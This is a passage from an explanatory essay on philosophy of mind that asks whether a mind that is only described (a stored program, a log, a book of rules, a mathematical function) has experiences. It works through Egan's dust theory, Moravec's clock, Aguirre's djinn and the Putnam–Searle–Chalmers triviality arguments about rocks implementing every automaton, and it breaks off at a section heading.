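# Must a mind be physically instantiated to be conscious? Described minds, "reality fluid" and the hard problem

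## What is the difference between a described mind and a running one?

A described mind is a mind that a text, a recording, a program or a mathematical structure specifies completely, whether or not anything runs it. A running mind is one that a physical process carries out, with each state causing the next. Human minds run in brains, and many philosophers and computer scientists think that a mind could also run in a computer. They usually argue that something is a mind because of its organisation, meaning how its parts affect one another, and that the material hardly matters. Since organisation can be written down, anyone who accepts this argument has to decide whether a mind that is only written down also has experiences and, if it doesn't, what running adds.

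A complete description of a mind settles how it would answer every possible question, and no character in literature is described that fully. Hofstadter and Dennett (1981), in *The Mind's I*, an anthology about selves and minds, included Robert Nozick's "Fiction", a short piece whose narrator declares himself a fictional character and tells his readers that they are fictional too. The piece raises the question of whether the suffering of Hamlet or Lear, which happens only in a book, is real. Hamlet is a poor test because Shakespeare fixed only a few hours of his speech and action, and nothing in the play settles what he would say if someone asked for his shoe size.

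### One person in six forms

Ada is an imagined woman. At nine in the morning she has a slight headache, a friend asks whether she wants tea or coffee, and she says "tea". Suppose, to keep things simple, that her brain works in small time steps and without chance. Write $s_t$ for the whole state of her brain at step $t$, $x_t$ for what reaches it from her senses, and $y_t$ for what she says or does. Two rules then cover her:

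$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(s_t, x_t)$$

The rule $f$ gives her next state and $g$ gives her behaviour. Together with a starting state $s_0$ they specify Ada completely. (If brains involve chance, $f$ gives probabilities for the next state, and the six forms compare in much the same way.)

The first form is the living brain. Her neurons behave according to $f$, although nobody has written $f$ down. The state in which she hears the question causes the state in which she has settled on tea.

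In the second form, a computer runs a program that simulates this brain neuron by neuron. The material changes from cells to silicon, but a good enough simulation preserves the causal pattern, so the voltages that represent $s_0$ cause the voltages that represent $s_1$. Finding Ada's states in the machine requires an implementation mapping, a rule that pairs physical states with computational states. The engineers who built the machine can supply one.

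The third form is the same program on a disk in a drawer. The disk stores $f$, $g$ and $s_0$ as patches of magnetised metal, and no process takes $s_0$ to $s_1$, though anyone with a suitable computer could start her. *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007), a paper about copied brains, has a notation for the biological version of this case. It represents an individual as a pair $\{A, C\}$, where $A$ is a brain and $C$ its conscious experience, and assigns a brain with no activity the symbol $\phi_c$, for no consciousness. That is a natural premise, but someone who thinks that described minds have experiences would deny that it carries over to the disk.

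Hofstadter and Dennett's introduction opens with a more vivid version. A woman stranded on Mars steps into a teleporter, which takes her body apart, makes a molecule-by-molecule blueprint and beams it to Earth, where a receiver rebuilds her from fresh atoms. Hofstadter and Dennett use the story to ask whether the woman who steps out is the one who stepped in. One can also ask whether she is conscious in between. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to get from Mars to Earth, and for those minutes she exists only as a description. Few people would guess that she experiences anything during that time.

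The fourth form is a complete log of one run: $s_0, x_0, y_0, s_1, x_1, y_1$ and so on to the end of the morning. The log lists the states in which Ada has the headache and picks tea, whereas the disk only implies them once someone supplies the inputs. But the log lacks $f$, so unlike the program, it doesn't determine what Ada would have said if the friend had offered juice. Philosophers use "counterfactual" for a fact about what a system would have done if its state or input had been different.

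In the log, earlier states also no longer cause later ones. If we play the log back on a screen, $s_1$ appears after $s_0$, as it did in the original run. But if we alter $s_0$ in the file and play it again, the same $s_1$ appears, because it is read from the file and does not depend on the $s_0$ shown before it.

Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), another piece in the anthology, shows how someone might arrive at the log by small, reasonable-looking steps. Scientists keep a dying man's brain in a bath and give it pleasant experiences by making its neurons fire in the right patterns. A drunken watchman splits the brain in two. The scientists consider connecting the halves by wire, then by radio, but the signals would arrive late. So they fit each half with a cartridge that plays, at the right moments, the impulses the other half would have sent. A character named Cassander objects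 that one half no longer causes anything in the other. The reply is that neurons cannot detect where their impulses come from, and that if someone connected a mouth to the pieces, the man would report the same fun as before.

The scientists then use the same reply to drop the requirement that the two halves fire at the same time. Ten centuries later, each neuron sits in its own bath with its own attendant, and attendants replace worn neurons with new ones of the same type. One attendant, Spoilar, finally realizes that a single neuron of each type, firing once, would be enough for every possible experience, and that neurons already firing in any head would do. Spoilar asks, "So what are we all doing here?" Zuboff's scientists used the same reasoning to give up closeness, causal connection, timing and the identity of the cells. A reader who finds the end absurd has to identify which of these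 conditions the scientists should have kept. The most likely candidate is causal connection, which the log also lacks.

The fifth form is a book of rules and numbers from which a reader could work out Ada's replies. The idea comes from Hofstadter's dialogue "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain" (1981), in which Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a book that records Einstein's brain, with a page for each neuron. The numbers on each page specify how the neuron responds to signals from other neurons and how its settings change afterwards. A reader converts a spoken question into firings of the neurons for hearing, then follows the numbers from page to page, changing them as instructed. At the end, the reader converts the firings of other neurons into speech and gets the answer Einstein would have given.

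Ada's book is like the disk when it is closed: it stores a description that isn't running. When a patient reader works through it, the pencil marks for $s_0$ lead, through the reader's eyes and hand, to the pencil marks for $s_1$, so the description is running, though extremely slowly. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so at one second a page the reader would need about 2,700 years to update each of them once. If Ada takes a second to say "tea" and her brain needs a thousand such steps to do it, the friend would wait about 2.7 million years. The reader doesn't need to understand what the numbers represent or feel a headache. If anyone here has a headache, it is Ada, and she isn't located in any particular part of the arrangement.

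Hofstadter came to think that people can run one another's minds, though much more roughly. In a review of Hofstadter's later book *I Am a Strange Loop*, Stephen Cass describes Hofstadter's belief that when he brings his late wife Carol strongly to mind, a copy of her self becomes active in his brain, which is more than remembering her. On that view, a reader who understood Ada well enough might be able to run her without the book.

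In the sixth form, the disk, the log and the book have all been burned, but the functions $f$ and $g$ still exist in whatever sense mathematical objects do. The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 was 21 before anyone worked it out, and in the same way $f$ takes the state with the question in it to the state after it, whether or not anybody has ever written $f$ down. Whether Euclid's method "gives" 21 before someone carries it out is mostly a matter of words. We can say that the answer exists and that nobody has computed it, and no puzzle remains. But with Ada, there still seems to be a question of whether her head hurts.

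The sixth Ada includes her inner states. A function that only paired every possible history of inputs with Ada's reply would leave them out. Many different versions of $f$ would give the same replies, so that function would determine what she says but not what goes on inside her.

### What the terms mean

*Experience* here means phenomenal consciousness. Thomas Nagel gave the standard test: a creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature, from its own point of view. Ada's headache is an experience because it hurts. Hofstadter and Dennett give a brick, a pocket calculator and an apple as examples of things that fail the test, since they have insides but no point of view.

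*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role. On this view, Ada's headache is whatever state tends to follow a bad night's sleep and tends to make her rub her temples and look for an aspirin. Computational functionalists add that the role is a computation, so the Ada in the computer has the headache too if the program is right. Functionalists disagree about how much detail the program must reproduce. *Questioning Computationalism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes coarse-grained from fine-grained functionalism when discussing Dennett's suggestion that intelligence may depend on neurons competing and having to work for their energy. The essay says this suggestion seemed baffling at first, since software can simulate competition. A fine-grained functionalist might require Ada's simulated neurons to compete for energy, while a coarse-grained one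 would require only the larger patterns in her thinking.

The *structural view* goes further than functionalism by holding that a system's relations and dynamics settle everything about it, including experience. On this view, $f$, $g$ and the sequence of Ada's states together settle whether her head hurts. A functionalist can still insist that the states must really cause one another, but someone who holds the structural view has to explain what real causation adds to the pattern.

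A *substrate* is the physical material or system that runs a mind. Ada's substrate is neurons in the first form and silicon in the second. According to Physics Today's review of *I Am a Strange Loop*, Hofstadter considers the brain's physical make-up irrelevant to explaining consciousness. A concrete thing or process *instantiates* a structure when it actually has that structure. Ada's brain instantiates $f$, while a page with $f$ printed on it only specifies $f$, though the page does instantiate some structure of its own, such as an arrangement of ink.

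The *hard problem* is explaining why physical or functional processes come with experience at all. A neuroscientist could explain every step from Ada's bad night to her hand on her temple and still not have explained why the headache hurts. A *zombie* is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. A zombie Ada would ask for tea and rub her temples but feel no pain. Some philosophers argue from such cases that the physical facts about a person don't settle whether that person has experience.

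*Measure* is a weight on worlds or experiences that determines how much each should count when predicting what one will observe. Suppose 999 computers run Ada in a blue room and one runs her in a red room. She knows this, but her eyes are shut. If every run has equal measure, she should expect to see blue with probability 0.999 when she opens them.

### Four questions about Ada

People who argue about described minds often mix up four questions. Does the described Ada exist? Does she have experiences? How much weight should anyone give her when predicting what they will observe? Does she matter morally?

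It is easy to grant that a described mind exists in some sense. Hofstadter and Dennett point out that "The Star-Spangled Banner" would survive the burning of the paper in the Library of Congress, and that $\pi$ has no place or date. They put minds nearer to the anthem than to $\pi$, among things that have histories and can change without being lumps of matter. The anthology's *Further Reading* notes trace a related thought to Dennett's first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), which compares the existence of minds to that of voices. Perhaps the log, the closed book and the function all exist in one of these ways. But that wouldn't show that they have experiences, since the anthem exists without having any.

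Suppose that logs have experiences, and that someone photocopies the log of Ada in the red room a million times. People who accept that logs have experiences could still disagree about whether Ada, with her eyes shut, should now expect to see red. One could say yes, because there are a million more experiences of red. Another could say that the copies all describe a single experience. A third could say that a log's experiences have almost no weight compared with those of a running computer.

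A large measure doesn't make a mind morally important either. If most of the total measure belongs to versions of Ada who stare at a blank wall, feel neither pleasure nor pain, and want nothing, then she should mostly expect experiences like theirs. But on the view that only wellbeing and suffering count morally, these versions give nobody a reason to do anything. Conversely, the Ada on the disk may have no experiences, yet it might still be wrong to wipe the disk, much as it is wrong to kill a patient under deep anaesthesia who would have woken up.

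### The main answers

Ada's replies can't show which versions of her have experiences, because the living brain, the running program and the reader with the book are all set up to give the same answer, "tea". This is a sharper case of the problem of other minds, which is that each person knows experience from the inside only in their own case and has to judge everyone else from the outside. Similarity helps with other people, since Ada's friend has a brain much like hers, but the book has no brain to compare.

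So the disagreement is over theory. The main positions differ as follows on the second question, the one about experience.

| Answer | Which forms of Ada have experiences |
|---|---|
| All structures | All six, including the function that nobody has written down |
| Only causal processes | The brain, the running program, and the book while someone works through it |
| Only certain physical systems | The brain; the running program only if its hardware has the right physical features, which may rule out ordinary computers |
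| Degrees of measure | Possibly all six, with very different weights |
| No fact of the matter | The brain does; for some or all of the others, "has experiences" has no definite answer and people may choose how to use the words |

Some of the rows are compatible with each other. Someone could hold that only causal processes have experiences and also that some of these processes have more measure than others. Someone who thinks that only certain physical systems qualify will usually require a causal process as well, since a brain with the right chemistry but no activity is like the disk in the drawer.

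## Why might a mind that is only described have experiences?

Few people start out thinking that a closed book can have a headache. Those who end up there usually begin with the running program and change how it runs, a little at a time, until nothing runs at all. Danny Yee (1995), in a review of the novel *Permutation City*, describes where this leads: if mathematical relationships are all that matter, no important difference remains between the actual and the possible. For Ada, the argument goes like this:

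1. A computer that simulates Ada's brain in enough detail has her experiences, including the headache.
2. Running the simulation slowly, or pausing it, makes no difference to those experiences.
3. Carrying out its steps in a different order makes no difference.
4. Carrying them out in different places makes no difference.
5. Encoding her states differently makes no difference.
6. So nothing about the running makes a difference.
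7. So the run can go, and Ada has the same experiences when nothing runs her.

Premise 1 is computational functionalism, and someone who thinks that Ada needs neurons can stop there. Premises 2, 4 and 5 look safe to most functionalists. Suppose the computer stops overnight with $s_{500}$ in memory and works out $s_{501}$ in the morning. It gets the same $s_{501}$ as it would have without the pause, so Ada still says "tea" and remembers no gap. Copying $s_{500}$ to a machine in another city and carrying on there doesn't change $s_{501}$ either. As for encoding, let $c$ be a code that turns each state $s$ into some other string of digits $c(s)$. The computer then needs a translated rule $f'$ such that

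$$f'(c(s), x) = c(f(s, x)),$$

and the coded states follow one another exactly as the originals did.

Premise 3 is more doubtful because it covers two kinds of reordering. The first is within one time step. Each simulated neuron's new value depends only on the old values, so the computer can update the neurons in any order and get the same result. The second is reordering whole states. The computer gets $s_5$ by applying $f$ to $s_4$, so it can't produce $s_5$ first unless it has some other way of finding it. Step 7 depends heavily on reordering whole states, and the best-known defence of doing so comes from science fiction.

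### Durham's experiments

In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), technicians in 2045 can scan a brain and build a "Copy", a software model of the person. Paul Durham experiments on a Copy he has made of himself, which runs seventeen times slower than a brain. In the first experiment, the Copy repeatedly counts to ten while Durham lengthens the interval between complete descriptions of its brain from one millisecond to ten seconds. A second Copy, with the same sensory input and the standard interval, serves as a control.

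In the last trial, the computer goes from one complete description to another ten seconds later, with only partial results in between. The Copy still counts aloud, and when he prods a cut on his arm, it stings. He is nervous but notices nothing odd. He concludes, with some embarrassment, that he would feel the same if people had done the calculations over thousands of years by flicking abacus beads.

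The second experiment scrambles the order in which the computer produces the Copy's life. He experiences it as ABCDE, although the computer produces it as DBCEA. From this he infers that only the pattern matters and that cause and effect are irrelevant. He then imagines a faulty computer that jumps from state to state for a thousand years because of electrical noise. The noise is very unlikely to produce a coherent minute of thought in the right order. But if order in time doesn't matter, the states that make up such a minute could be scattered anywhere across the thousand years.

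The last step is to remove the computer. Any large enough collection of random events, which the novel calls the dust, would contain the states of the Copy's mind somewhere. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) traces the idea to an earlier novelette, "Dust", in which the universe has no space or time, only random events, and observers and their worlds are patterns that "assemble" themselves from those events.

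The Copy thinks of an objection: by the same reasoning, every big enough rock contains Michelangelo's *David*, even if nobody carves it. He answers that a statue needs someone outside to see its outline, while a mind includes its own observer, who can connect the scattered states from within. But this helps only if those states already form an observer, which is the point in dispute.

In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, Egan concedes that the computer in these scenes almost certainly couldn't reach the state of a simulated brain at ten seconds without computing thousands of states in between. A reader pointed out that an algorithm called Hashlife can sometimes skip huge numbers of steps in a much simpler system, the Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Egan doubts that anything similar would work for a human body, because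 even in the Game of Life, Hashlife is unlikely to help with configurations that perform complex computations.

Egan suggests a possible version of the experiment. Durham could declare one encoding of the Copy "canonical" and compute all the intermediate states in another, obscure encoding. He would then have the state at ten seconds and could produce the earlier canonical states in any order.

This makes the experiment feasible but removes most of its force. The computer has run the Copy in disguised form, from start to finish and in the normal order. By premise 5 the disguise makes no difference, so the experiences already occurred during that run. The scrambled canonical states produced afterwards may be only a shuffled record of it.

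Second, Egan concedes that the experiments prove nothing. The starting state determines the final state however the computer gets there, so the Copy would remember counting normally even if he had felt nothing during those ten seconds. In the novel, the Copy partly recognizes this when he reflects that pain is more than the memory of pain.

The same problem affects premises 2, 4 and 5. Ada remembers no gap after a pause because the pause did not change her memory, and that would be true on any theory of experience. So people who accept these premises do so because of functionalism.

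In the novel, Durham sells rich Copies a refuge, a simulated world that he will start on ordinary computers and then switch off, believing that it will carry on in the dust. Shalizi objects in *Simulated Leibniz*, his review of the book, that if the dust theory is true, the refuge exists already, whatever Durham does. If step 7 is right, starting a simulation never brings anyone into existence. Shalizi took about half a day to argue himself out of the dust theory and still wasn't certain that it was wrong. Egan doesn't take it very seriously, mainly because our world is more orderly than the theory would lead us to expect, but he says he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds.

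### The djinn's shortcut

In *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre tells a story that provides a legitimate way to jump to a later state, which Egan's experiment lacked. A djinn wants a particular human to suffer over and over. It believes that a computation of the human's suffering is as good as real suffering, so it decides to simulate all the matter in the human and the surroundings, using quantum mechanics to be safe.

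Quantum mechanics represents the human and the surroundings by a list of complex numbers, each of which we can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. In the story, the number of entries in the list has more than $10^{29}$ digits. Schrödinger's equation determines how the list changes from one moment to the next, and the djinn works through it one small step at a time. At first it also repeatedly picks one of the branching possibilities and discards the rest, but it has no good rule for when to do this, so it stops discarding them. This leaves more versions of the human to suffer, and the simulation now follows only Schrödinger's equation.

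The work is exhausting, and the djinn looks for a quicker method. Some quantum states have a definite energy, and these change in a very simple way: the state $\phi_n$, with energy $E_n$, stays the same except that its arrow turns at a constant rate. Every starting state is a sum of such energy states. So if $\psi(0)$ is the human's state at the start,

$$\psi(0) = \sum_n c_n \phi_n, \qquad \psi(t) = \sum_n c_n e^{-iE_n t/\hbar}\, \phi_n.$$

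The number $c_n$ is the arrow for energy state $n$, and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature. The factor $e^{-iE_n t/\hbar}$ turns the arrow through an angle proportional to the time $t$ without changing its length. Finding the energy states means solving a huge matrix problem, called diagonalisation. But once the djinn has solved it, it can put any time into the formula and get the human's state at that time.

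A small example shows why no intermediate steps are necessary. Suppose a particle can be in a left-hand or a right-hand box and has only two energy states, each with a phase that can be pictured as a rotating arrow. The particle is on the left when the arrows point the same way and on the right when they point in opposite directions. They start out aligned, and one gains a full turn on the other every second. After 100.5 seconds it has gained 100.5 turns, so the arrows point in opposite directions and the particle is on the right. We can calculate this without working out where the particle was at any time in between.

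The djinn then starts to worry. If it computes only a tenth of the moments, does the human suffer a tenth as much? Would a single moment be enough, if the human remembers suffering in it? Perhaps the suffering began during the diagonalisation, or one step before it finished. But diagonalisation only rewrites the same state in other terms, like a change of coordinates, so perhaps the suffering began as soon as the djinn picked a starting state and an equation, before it calculated anything. Then the djinn accidentally imagines a slightly different starting state, from which the human turns out extremely happy. It can't believe that imagining this state has just made someone happy.

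Diagonalisation is a poor candidate because it uses only the Hamiltonian, the part of the mathematics that covers energies and forces, which is the same for the human in agony and the human in bliss. They differ in their starting arrows $c_n$. Evaluating $\psi(t)$ at particular times looks more promising, since that at least produces states with suffering in them. But the djinn doesn't calculate any of these states from the one before, so it could calculate Tuesday's before Monday's, which Durham's computer could not do.

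The comparison with a change of coordinates is, I think the djinn should have noticed, where the reasoning slips.

A physicist could describe a living person's state as a sum of turning arrows, and the person's toothache would continue, because a new description doesn't change the person. In the djinn's case, the calculation is the only thing happening, so using a new method changes what happens.

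Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time gives 5,050, and so does multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. Only the first method passes through 4,950 on the way. In *Three consistent positions for computationalists*, the LessWrong user dfranke asks whether consciousness depends on the function, meaning which outputs go with which inputs, or on the algorithm, meaning the steps in between. Someone who answers "the algorithm" can say that the step-by-step simulation involves suffering and the shortcut doesn't, even though both give the same state at every time. They would still have to tell the djinn how many steps it can skip, since every practical simulation skips some.

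### Moravec's clock

The roboticist Hans Moravec reaches the same conclusion in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998) by changing the encoding. Egan describes the essay's ideas as essentially identical to the dust theory. Moravec begins with a simulated person in a simulated world. He points out that the relationships inside that world stay the same whether the computer runs quickly, slowly or intermittently, and whether it stores numbers in binary or Roman numerals. People outside need a program to translate the numbers into pictures, but the simulated person doesn't.

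Moravec then accepts every mathematically possible translation, because he sees no obvious cutoff. A translation that is impractical today might be easy with a better computer. One possible translation is a huge table that pairs each state of the machine with a view of the simulated world. With such a table, a ticking clock can simulate anything. For Ada, the table would pair the first tick with $s_0$, the second with $s_1$, and so on. But then the clock is superfluous, because anyone can read the table without it. Moravec concludes that the implementation can be "transformed away to nothing".

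Ada's table is her log with tick numbers added. The clock supplies only those numbers, and somebody had to work out Ada's states to write the table. One could therefore take the example to show that a clock doesn't simulate Ada at all. Moravec's point that there is no exact cutoff doesn't rule this out, because the clock could still be a clear case of something that doesn't simulate her, just as midnight is clearly night even though dusk has no exact end.

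Moravec instead becomes a Platonist, someone who thinks that mathematical objects exist whether or not anybody thinks of them. On his view, the relationships that make up a mind exist independently, and a robot, a book or a brain is only a way of looking at them. He considers the objection that people can interact with a running simulation but not with a script. He replies that a script can have branches, like the old teaching books that sent readers to different pages depending on their answers, and that even a human is mathematically a compact encoding of a script with responses to every possible history of inputs. This accounts for Ada's conversation, but her replies don't settle whether she has a headache.

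In *Existence as Ascription*, Moravec (1999) adds a story about a conscious AI that lives in a virtual world inside a computer. An experimenter talks to it through a translating box until an accident kills the experimenter and destroys the box. The computer keeps running. Years later someone rebuilds the box from the experimenter's notes, and the AI talks at length about its life in the meantime. Moravec concludes that the AI was there all along because it was observing itself, and that this means accepting every possible interpretation that contains a self-aware observer.

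The first half of that conclusion is persuasive, but the computer stayed on throughout. If the accident had also cut the power, the AI would have had nothing to report about those years. So the example supports the view that a mind doesn't need anyone observing it, but it doesn't settle whether a mind needs a machine.

### Does the last step follow?

A debtor can repay a loan in coins or by bank transfer, early or late, in one payment or fifty. No particular way of paying is necessary, but the lender would be surprised to hear that no payment is necessary. The move from step 6 to step 7 looks like the same mistake. Let $R_1, R_2, \dots$ be all the acceptable ways of running Ada, and let $E$ stand for her having the headache. A functionalist can hold that

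$$E \iff R_1 \lor R_2 \lor \cdots$$

Then no single $R_i$ is necessary, because another would do, and yet without any of them there is no headache.

Algorithms for other tasks seem to do nothing until something runs them. An image-recognition program can run on any suitable computer, at any speed, but it doesn't sort any photographs until a computer runs it. The philosopher Paul Schweizer argues more generally, in a paper on computation, that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, doesn't exist in time or space, and that an actual computation requires some arrangement of matter and energy.

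A defender of described minds can reply that we need a machine in our world to sort photographs because we want the sorted photographs here, whereas Ada's headache is hers and doesn't have to reach us. The function also assigns "cat" to a given photograph whether or not anyone runs it. So the photograph example doesn't prove that Ada has to be run to have a headache, but it does show that a process can need an implementation even when any implementation will do.

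A commenter on *Three consistent positions for computationalists* thinks that experience may well depend on computational structure and not on every physical detail, because many different physical causes can make a person hear the same high-pitched sound. But the commenter also thinks that some physical structure has to match the computation, and that the computation's abstract existence doesn't guarantee consciousness.

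After Durham has slowed the Copy down, scattered him and shuffled him, it is hard to say what is left of the running that could still matter. The defender's best reply is to look for what all the acceptable runs have in common, and the obvious candidate is that each state causes the next. This is true of a paused run, a run in a strange code and a run that moves between cities, but not of the shuffled printout, the clock or the dust. So the changes in premises 2, 4 and 5 can all be harmless, at least for ordinary codes, because they preserve this causal link, while reordering whole states removes it. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *time panpsychism and substrate independence* similarly objects to the final step that a simulation that only might have run "loses actual occurrence", and that this loss could affect consciousness.

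Opponents of the argument therefore have several places to stop, each with its own cost:

- They can reject premise 1 and deny that the simulated Ada feels anything. They then have to explain why cells matter when the simulation reproduces every relevant state and transition.
- They can accept premise 3 for steps within a state and reject it for whole states. Egan's reply is that causality is nothing more than correlation between states, so they need an account of causes on which it is something more.
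- They can limit premise 5 to codes that leave most of the work to the machine, which excludes Moravec's clock. They then have to say roughly how much work the code may do.
- They can accept each change by itself but deny that all of them are harmless together. A slow run and a scattered run might both be fine while a slow, scattered, shuffled and encrypted one is not, though it would help to know which combination does the damage.
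- They can accept everything up to step 6 and reject step 7, on the ground that a run has to happen even if nothing about its manner matters. This is the smallest departure from the argument. It leaves them to explain how the bare fact that something happens could make a pattern hurt.

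## Does a rock already run every mind?

People who say that Ada has no headache until something runs her usually assume that very few things run her. Several philosophers have argued that, on the most natural definition of running a program, almost any physical object runs every program. Their arguments are called triviality arguments because they would make it trivial to say that a brain runs a particular program. If they are right, an ordinary rock already runs Ada, and she doesn't need a computer or a patient reader.

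On this definition, called the simple mapping account, an object runs a program if, under some implementation mapping, its physical states follow one another in the order the program requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces the account to papers Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. The account puts no limit on which mappings count.

### A pail, a wall and a rock

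The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss thought of an early example, which William Lycan first discussed in print in 1981. A pail of water contains a huge number of microscopic processes, and some of them might happen to match a human program for a short time.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, makes the bolder claim that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, says a typical wall contains more than $10^{25}$ atoms, but adds that a reader could reasonably ask Searle to show that the pattern is there.

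Searle doesn't rely much on the wall example, and he thinks a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude it. His deeper objection is that being a 0 or a 1 isn't a physical property. Something is a carburettor because of its physical effects, so nobody proposes making one out of pigeons. But people do say that pigeons trained to peck in the right way could be a computer, because anything can serve as a 0 if someone treats it as one.

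In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam proves that every ordinary open system runs every finite automaton. Searle's wall example has no such proof. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, and a finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each. Chalmers goes through the proof in detail in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). A small example uses a rock over four minutes and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

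1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, and Putnam argues that some of these influences act like a clock.
2. Let $r_1$ be the collection of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, and define $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$ in the same way for the other minutes. The collections don't overlap, because no total state comes back.
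3. Let $a$ be the state of being in either $r_1$ or $r_3$, and let $b$ be the state of being in either $r_2$ or $r_4$.
4. Pair $a$ with A and $b$ with B.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's state | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $r_4$ |
| After grouping | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ | $b$ |
| Automaton's state | A | B | A | B |

The rock has gone through $a, b, a, b$, as the automaton requires, so by the simple mapping account it has run the automaton.

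Ordinary computers depend on the same kind of grouping as step 3, even though the step may look like cheating. Many different arrangements of electrons count as the same 1 in a computer's memory. Chalmers doesn't object to the grouping, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule it out.

The method extends easily to Ada. Suppose we simulate her friend and the kitchen along with her, so the simulation needs no outside input. We can then pair intervals of the rock's morning with the states in her log. This is the same construction as Moravec's clock, but Putnam offers it as a proof about physical objects and draws the opposite conclusion.

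### The dilemma for functionalism

If every rock runs every program, computational functionalists seem committed to saying that every rock has Ada's headache, along with every other headache a program could produce. They have to accept this or give up the idea that running the right program is enough to have a mind. Putnam, who had helped introduce functionalism, gave up that idea.

Putnam grants that we can exclude the rock because it can't answer a question about tea. We can't pair inputs and outputs with just anything, so a system has to behave like Ada to count as running an automaton with her behaviour. But he argues that every system with the right behaviour runs every automaton with that behaviour, whatever goes on inside the system.

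Chalmers illustrates the problem with two machines that print 0 whatever number they receive. The first does nothing else, while the second checks whether the number is prime before printing. If Putnam's argument is right, the first machine also runs the second machine's program. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists could no longer say that Ada's inner states matter as well as her replies.

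The remaining way out is to reject the simple mapping account, and most of Putnam's critics have taken it.

### What the rock would have done

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates what is wrong with the mapping using a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature $T$ to $T+1$, $T+2$ and $T+3$. If we pair these temperatures with 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to run a program that alternates between 0 and 1. But the sun warms the rock, so being at $T$ doesn't make it go to $T+1$. If someone brought the rock to $T$ in the evening, it might well cool down.

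Chalmers therefore requires the transitions to be reliable, meaning that if the system were in $a$, however it got there, it would have to go into $b$. Putnam's rock doesn't meet this requirement, because slightly different conditions could have put it into some other state. Putnam argues that an all-knowing observer could predict the change from $a$ to $b$, but this observer also knows everything that will affect the rock during the next interval. Chalmers objects that the prediction has to come from the rock's present state alone.

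The mapping must also cover states that the run never visits. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, and the rule takes C to D and D to C. The rock went through $a, b, a, b$, and nothing about it corresponds to C. Putnam's mapping therefore captures only a trace, the list of states in one run. The rock at best matches Ada's log, and nothing in the rock corresponds to $f$.

### A watch and a dial

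This reply seems to settle the matter, but Chalmers goes on to show that it doesn't. Suppose we attach a clock and a dial to the rock. The clock goes through its readings in order whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Write $[i, j]$ for clock reading $i$ and dial setting $j$, and pair them with the four-state automaton like this:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
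|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

The dial was at 1, so the rock went through A, B, A, B. If the dial had been at 2, the rock would have gone through C, D, C, D. So the transitions are reliable, and the unvisited states behave correctly too. With enough dial settings, this works for any automaton that takes no input. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain something that can serve as a dial, such as marks on a rock. Sprevak points out that adding a wristwatch would supply the clock.

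Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong way to describe a mind. Each of their states can lead to only one next state, whereas Ada would have gone into a different state if her friend had offered juice. The watch would run the same way whatever the friend offered, so the rock with the watch doesn't run Ada's mind once we require the right response to every possible input.

But Chalmers finds a way around this requirement too. He considers a system with a dial and an input memory, which records everything the system receives. Every history of inputs leaves this system in a different physical state, which we can pair with the state the automaton would be in after the same history. So the lazy machine runs the prime-testing program, provided it keeps a record of its inputs. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but says "we are stuck with it". By the same reasoning,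 any two people who behave alike would have the same mind if both carried a video camera and a dial. The argument no longer implies that rocks have minds, but it leaves functionalism uncomfortably close to behaviourism.

### Separate parts

So far the automaton's states have had no parts, although Ada's brain has billions of neurons that affect one another. In his final proposal, Chalmers describes minds with what he calls combinatorial state automata, whose states are lists of separate values. To run one, a system must have a separate physical region for each value. The regions must also affect one another as the automaton's rules require for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

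This requires much more. An automaton with ten parts, each either on or off, has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states, and each state has one transition to a next state. A ten-step run shows at most ten of these transitions, so a mapping built from that run may get the other 1,014 wrong. Each transition has to set ten parts correctly, which leaves 10,140 on-or-off values. Coin tosses would get them all right about once in $10^{3052}$ attempts. If we treat each of Ada's 86 billion neurons as either on or off, the number of possible states has about 26 billion digits.

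The rock with the watch can't meet the condition because no region of it stands for, say, the third part of the automaton, so we can't switch that part and leave the others alone. For the same reason, Chalmers rejects Searle's claim that a wall runs WordStar. The wall almost certainly lacks the causal organisation that the program requires.

A false implementation could still pass if every part kept a record of all the parts at every earlier step, since each new state would then reveal the whole history. But with three parts, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long as at the start. With 86 billion parts, the records would have more symbols than the observable universe has atoms by the eighth step, or eight thousandths of a second into Ada's morning if her brain takes a thousand steps a second.

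Chalmers still thinks the definition should exclude such systems, even if nobody could build one. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open. The loophole has little bearing on whether actual rocks have conscious experiences.

### The price of a stricter definition

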